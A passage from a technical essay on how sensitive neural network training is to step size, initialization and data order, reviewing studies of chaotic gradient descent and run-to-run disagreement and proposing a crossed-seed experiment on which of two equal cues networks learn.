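Liang and Montúfar also trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients and squared error. They used the same initialization each time and varied only the step size η. Over a range of smaller step sizes, training was predictable at the edge of stability, with the final sharpness close to 2/η and the parameter norm varying smoothly with η. At larger step sizes, training became chaotic. Slightly different values of η gave very different results, and the final sharpness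 took almost every value below 2/η.

Another experiment added weight decay, fixed the step size and varied the initialization across a two-dimensional slice of parameter space. After 3,000 steps, the final loss and sharpness formed fractal patterns. These results show that the outcome of full-batch training can depend on tiny differences in initialization. They do not show how much the predictions varied, because two networks with different sharpness may still classify most images the same way.

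### Deterministic runs that resemble random ones

Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied a more extreme case, in which full-batch gradient descent never settles at all. They considered losses with a broad shape and very fine ripples, such as

f(x) = x⁴/4 + ε sin(x/ε)

with ε = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.1. The ripples are a millionth high, but their slope reaches 1, so they can move x by up to 0.1 in a single step. That is thousands of ripple widths, so where x lands on a ripple is practically unpredictable.

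Kong and Tao derive how fast two nearby runs separate. For this loss, their formula implies that a tiny difference grows by a factor of about η/(2ε), or 50,000, per step. Two runs that start 10⁻¹⁶ apart are typically more than a ripple apart after three steps.

The frequency with which x visits each region is much easier to predict. If f₀ is the broad part of the loss and σ² is the variance of the ripple slope, the density of visits is approximately proportional to

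exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²))

SGD with gradient noise of variance σ² would have approximately the same distribution as large-step gradient descent. The gradient descent run contains no randomness, so the same start always gives the same sequence. But across different starts, the position at a fixed step behaves like a random draw. When the broad shape of the loss has several valleys, runs from different starts may also stay in different valleys and follow different distributions.

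Kong and Tao saw something similar in a small network with five inputs, 16 hidden units and one output, which they trained with full-batch gradients to predict airfoil noise. From the same starting point, the run kept fluctuating at η = 0.02 but converged to a local minimum at η = 0.0005. Their proof of chaos covers only one-dimensional losses with sufficiently fine ripples, so it does not show that large networks behave this way.

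### How far small changes spread in ordinary training

The most detailed studies of repeated runs used mini-batches. Summers and Dinneen followed two image classifiers that differed only in the last bit of one initial weight. The classifiers' test accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both were close to 90% by the end of training.

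The networks' predictions differed more than their final accuracies did. Across many such runs, pairs of networks that differed by one bit disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Pairs with the same initialization but different data orders also disagreed on 10.6%, and pairs with nothing in common disagreed on 10.7%. In this setup, sharing an initialization made the predictions hardly any more alike.

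This result does not hold for every model or task. In linear classifiers, a one-bit change altered no test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. On handwritten digits, a one-bit change had less effect than a different initialization. Networks that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.54% for networks with different initializations.

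In paired runs by Kwok and colleagues, the early sensitivity faded quickly. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at initialization by 0.01% of their scale led to a large barrier, or rise in loss, between the two final networks. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training led to a much smaller barrier.

They then checked whether the two copies had learned the same hidden units in a different order. Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies computed different functions. A better matching method might have found a path without a barrier.

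The copies were more stable with larger batches, a longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises from a low value), or a wider, shallower network. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network lowered the barriers further but did not remove them for changes made at initialization. Larger batches have less gradient noise, so a full-batch run might be more stable still, but Kwok and colleagues did not test one.

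It is also unclear whether the edge of stability causes this early sensitivity. Most of the sensitivity had disappeared after 0.5% of training, while the learning rate was still rising. The distance between the copies also did not show the exponential growth expected near an unstable point of a simple linear system.

Kwok and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and continued training the copies with different batch orders and augmentation. Copies made very early ended in separate minima, but copies made after the first few passes through the data ended in the same low-loss region, with no barrier on the straight line between them. By then, the shared training had determined the region, whatever the later data order.

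Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then varied the data order or another source of randomness. Their result seems to contradict the previous one, because test accuracy varied nearly as much as when the randomness was present from the start. The two findings are compatible, since networks in the same low-loss region can still disagree on individual images. Barriers are therefore too coarse a measure to show whether two runs rely on the same cue.

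### Crossing the seeds

Varying one seed at a time cannot tell us how much each seed contributes. Suppose that each run receives a score R, which is 1 if it relies entirely on one cue and −1 if it relies entirely on the other. The table gives two possible outcomes for two initializations and two data orders:

| | Outcome A, order 1 | Outcome A, order 2 | Outcome B, order 1 | Outcome B, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
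| Initialization 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Initialization 2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In outcome A, the initialization determines which cue wins, and the data order makes only a small difference. In outcome B, R averages zero for each initialization and for each data order, so only the combination of the two seeds matters. An experimenter who varied only one seed there would see R swing between 0.8 and −0.8 and might conclude that this seed alone was responsible.

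To separate these effects, one can write the score of a run with initialization i and data order j as

Rᵢⱼ = μ + Aᵢ + Bⱼ + Cᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, A and B are the separate effects of the two seeds, and C is the effect of their combination. Varying only the initialization gives a variance of var(A) + var(C). Varying only the data order gives var(B) + var(C), and varying both gives the sum of all three.

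Squaring and subtracting the standard deviations given earlier from *Pre-training under infinite compute* attributes roughly 23% of the variance in a language model's final loss to the initialization, 14% to the data order and 63% to their combination. These shares are only illustrative, because each standard deviation comes from five runs and is uncertain by about a third. They also describe only the loss, and two networks with the same loss can use different cues.

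A decisive experiment would need two cues that predict every training label equally well. For example, each training image could show two handwritten digits of the same class side by side, at equal brightness. The training set would also include a copy of each image with the digits swapped, to make the two sides equally informative. Each test image would show two different digits, and R would be the share of test images that the network labels by the left digit minus the share that it labels by the right one.

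The average of R should be close to zero whether or not each network picks a side, because the two sides are interchangeable. The spread of R distinguishes the two cases. If every run scores near zero, the networks use both digits about equally. If half the runs score near 1 and half near −1, each network has picked one side.

The design would cross four factors:

- **Initialization:** 20 seeds.
- **Data order:** 20 seeds.
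- **Step size:** four values, from one that never reaches the edge of stability to one close to divergence.
- **Batch size:** 50, 500 and the full training set.

The two mini-batch sizes require 3,200 runs. Full-batch training needs only 80, because the data order has no effect when the arithmetic is deterministic. Summers and Dinneen trained 700 networks for their main comparison alone, so the experiment is feasible with small networks. The runs should omit batch normalization, dropout and augmentation, stop at the same training loss, and record the sharpness. More full-batch runs, each with one weight changed by a single bit, would measure how sensitive training is to tiny differences.

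If large steps alone lead every run to the same choice, the variance across full-batch runs should fall towards zero as the step size grows. If the initialization determines the choice, as in the model with two squared weights, that variance should stay large at every step size, and var(A) should also dominate in the mini-batch runs. If training amplifies tiny differences, var(C) should dominate in the mini-batch runs, and changing one bit should alter R in the full-batch runs. If the variance is higher with small batches than with the full batch at the same step size, that would show that gradient noise makes the choice less consistent.

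It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Summers and Dinneen varied the seeds separately or all together, but did not cross them or test conflicting cues. Barsbey and colleagues used two cues that were not equally predictive. Kwag and colleagues measured how fast a network fitted groups of images, not which cue it used.
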